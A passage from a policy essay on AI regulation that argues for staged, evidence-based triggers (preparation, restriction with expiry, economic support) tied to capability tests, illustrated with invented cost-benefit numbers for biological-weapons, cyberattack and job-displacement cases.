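As an invented example, suppose the limit on the risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people is one in 10,000 per year. Two groups try each year, and without AI each has a one-in-50,000 chance of success. The total risk is then about one in 25,000, so AI could multiply each group's chances by 2.5 before the risk reached the limit. If better screening of laboratory orders halved the groups' chances, AI could multiply them by five. The capability level that triggers action should therefore change with society's defences.

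Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a trigger too strict if, for example, attackers lack access to the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes the related point that two equally capable models can warrant different release rules, for instance if only one has a freely available substitute.

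The weakness of this method is that its risk estimates may be unreliable. AI has caused few disasters from which to calculate a rate, and companies have an incentive to produce low numbers. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. The acceptable level of risk is also disputed. Across other industries and countries, limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform capability triggers, but not determine them, until the estimates improve.

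Progress since then has been uneven. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses expected harm to derive a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though important uncertainties remain. It lacks a key input for biological weapons: expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. A regulator could therefore probably justify a numerical trigger for cyberattacks sooner than one for biological weapons.

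### A staged design

These arguments support a law that requires stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) favours a similar approach called "monitor and adapt", which already shapes Dutch flood protection and American financial supervision. Under this approach, an evaluation must show that it is time to take the next step, but it need not predict when harm will occur.

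| Response | What sets it off | What follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A test result reaches a published level | Independent tests, incident reports, tighter security, early access for defenders | Review every two years |
| Restriction | Stronger evidence of danger, such as a controlled trial or a near miss, and no cheaper measure that works as well | Limits on access, on publishing a model's parameters or on using it inside the company | After six months, unless the regulator publishes reasons to renew it |
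| Economic support | An observed fall in employment or pay | Longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance, retraining | When the indicator recovers |

Capability alone is enough to justify preparation, because preparatory measures are cheap and provide evidence for later decisions. It can also justify a restriction if acting later would prevent almost none of the harm, the test is good enough to change the decision, and better defences would not work nearly as well. In such a case, a government does not have to wait for an attack, since a controlled trial can show the danger without hurting anyone.

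Preparation is also easier to agree on. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes. Most thought that a company should disclose when its model exceeds a threshold, but they did not agree on what else the company should do. The survey may overstate support for thresholds in general, because the experts were not asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

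Lawmakers would have to create all these powers in advance. A Transformer article on if-then commitments warns that the law may arrive too late if legislation takes another 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire. The article still considers it premature to write specific tripwires into law, because nobody yet knows enough about which capabilities to look for. A legislature could instead write the procedure and the available measures into law and let a regulator set and update the tripwire levels.

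Expiry dates have a precedent in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date can be better than no regulation. But a restriction might expire while the danger remains, or a company might wait for it to end. The regulator should therefore be able to renew a restriction without a new law, provided it publishes its evidence. Reporting duties should continue unless a review ends them, because the other decisions depend on the information they supply.

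In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) would give capability a much smaller role. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and each use has its own risks. They argue that rules for the model itself end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and effects, and rely only sparingly on technical measures such as training compute. This works well for hiring or lending, where an identifiable company is responsible and existing law applies. It works less well against criminals, who do not follow rules about use, and for accidents that happen before a product has any users. A government can have rules for both models and uses, because the staged design does not replace the law on hiring or lending.

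### Three cases

The table applies the decision rule to one restriction in each of three fields. All the numbers are invented, and harm and cost are in the same units throughout.

| Restriction | *p* | *L* | *E* | *W* | *C* | Additional harm averted | Expected cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay publishing the parameters of a model that can advise on biological weapons | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
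| Limit access to a model that can break into common software | 50% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Limit how fast firms replace workers with AI | 30% | 50 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.75 | 7.0 |

In the biological case, an attack is unlikely but would be extremely harmful, and little could be done by the time anyone noticed it. The restriction passes the test, but it would fail if the chance of an attack were below about 0.04%, and nobody can reliably distinguish 0.04% from 0.1%. Preparation has a much wider margin. If stronger screening of orders for genetic material cost 0.05 and averted 20% of the harm, it would be worthwhile if the chance of an attack were above about 0.003%.

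A test showing that a model may help novices should therefore immediately trigger screening, tighter security and a controlled trial. During the trial, the company could offer the model on its own servers with biological safeguards, but it should delay publishing the parameters. If the trial shows that the model clearly improves novices' success, the regulator would extend the delay and limit detailed biological help to researchers whose identity and purpose have been verified. If the trial shows little effect, the delay should expire.

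A model that can break into common software calls for a shorter restriction. Attacks are likely but usually smaller, and acting late helps more because software makers can still publish fixes. Defenders also learn a lot from using such a model. This capability should first trigger early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, and a public count of the flaws they have fixed. A regulator would then limit general access only if important fixes were still missing and independent testers confirmed that the model could break into widely used software unaided.

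Such a restriction loses its value as other models catch up. With the numbers in the table, it is no longer worthwhile once *E* falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The regulator should check rival models before each renewal and lift the restriction early if one has caught up.

For jobs, by contrast, capability alone does not justify intervention. A limit on replacing workers would deprive the whole economy of some of the gains from AI. Acting late also works fairly well, because a government can pay benefits to people who have already lost their jobs. High scores on tests of professional work should lead only to better preparation, such as statistics on young workers in exposed occupations and computer systems that can pay extended benefits on time. A fall in employment or pay would then trigger the benefits.

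This conclusion depends on people being able to recover. Workers who leave the labour force may never return, and graduates who cannot find a first job may earn less for many years. If late action averted only 10% of the harm instead of 35%, the additional harm averted by the restriction would rise from 0.75 to 4.5, still below its false-alarm cost of 7. A restriction with half that false-alarm cost would then be worthwhile. A government considering such a restriction should therefore find out how many displaced workers return to similar work within a year or two.
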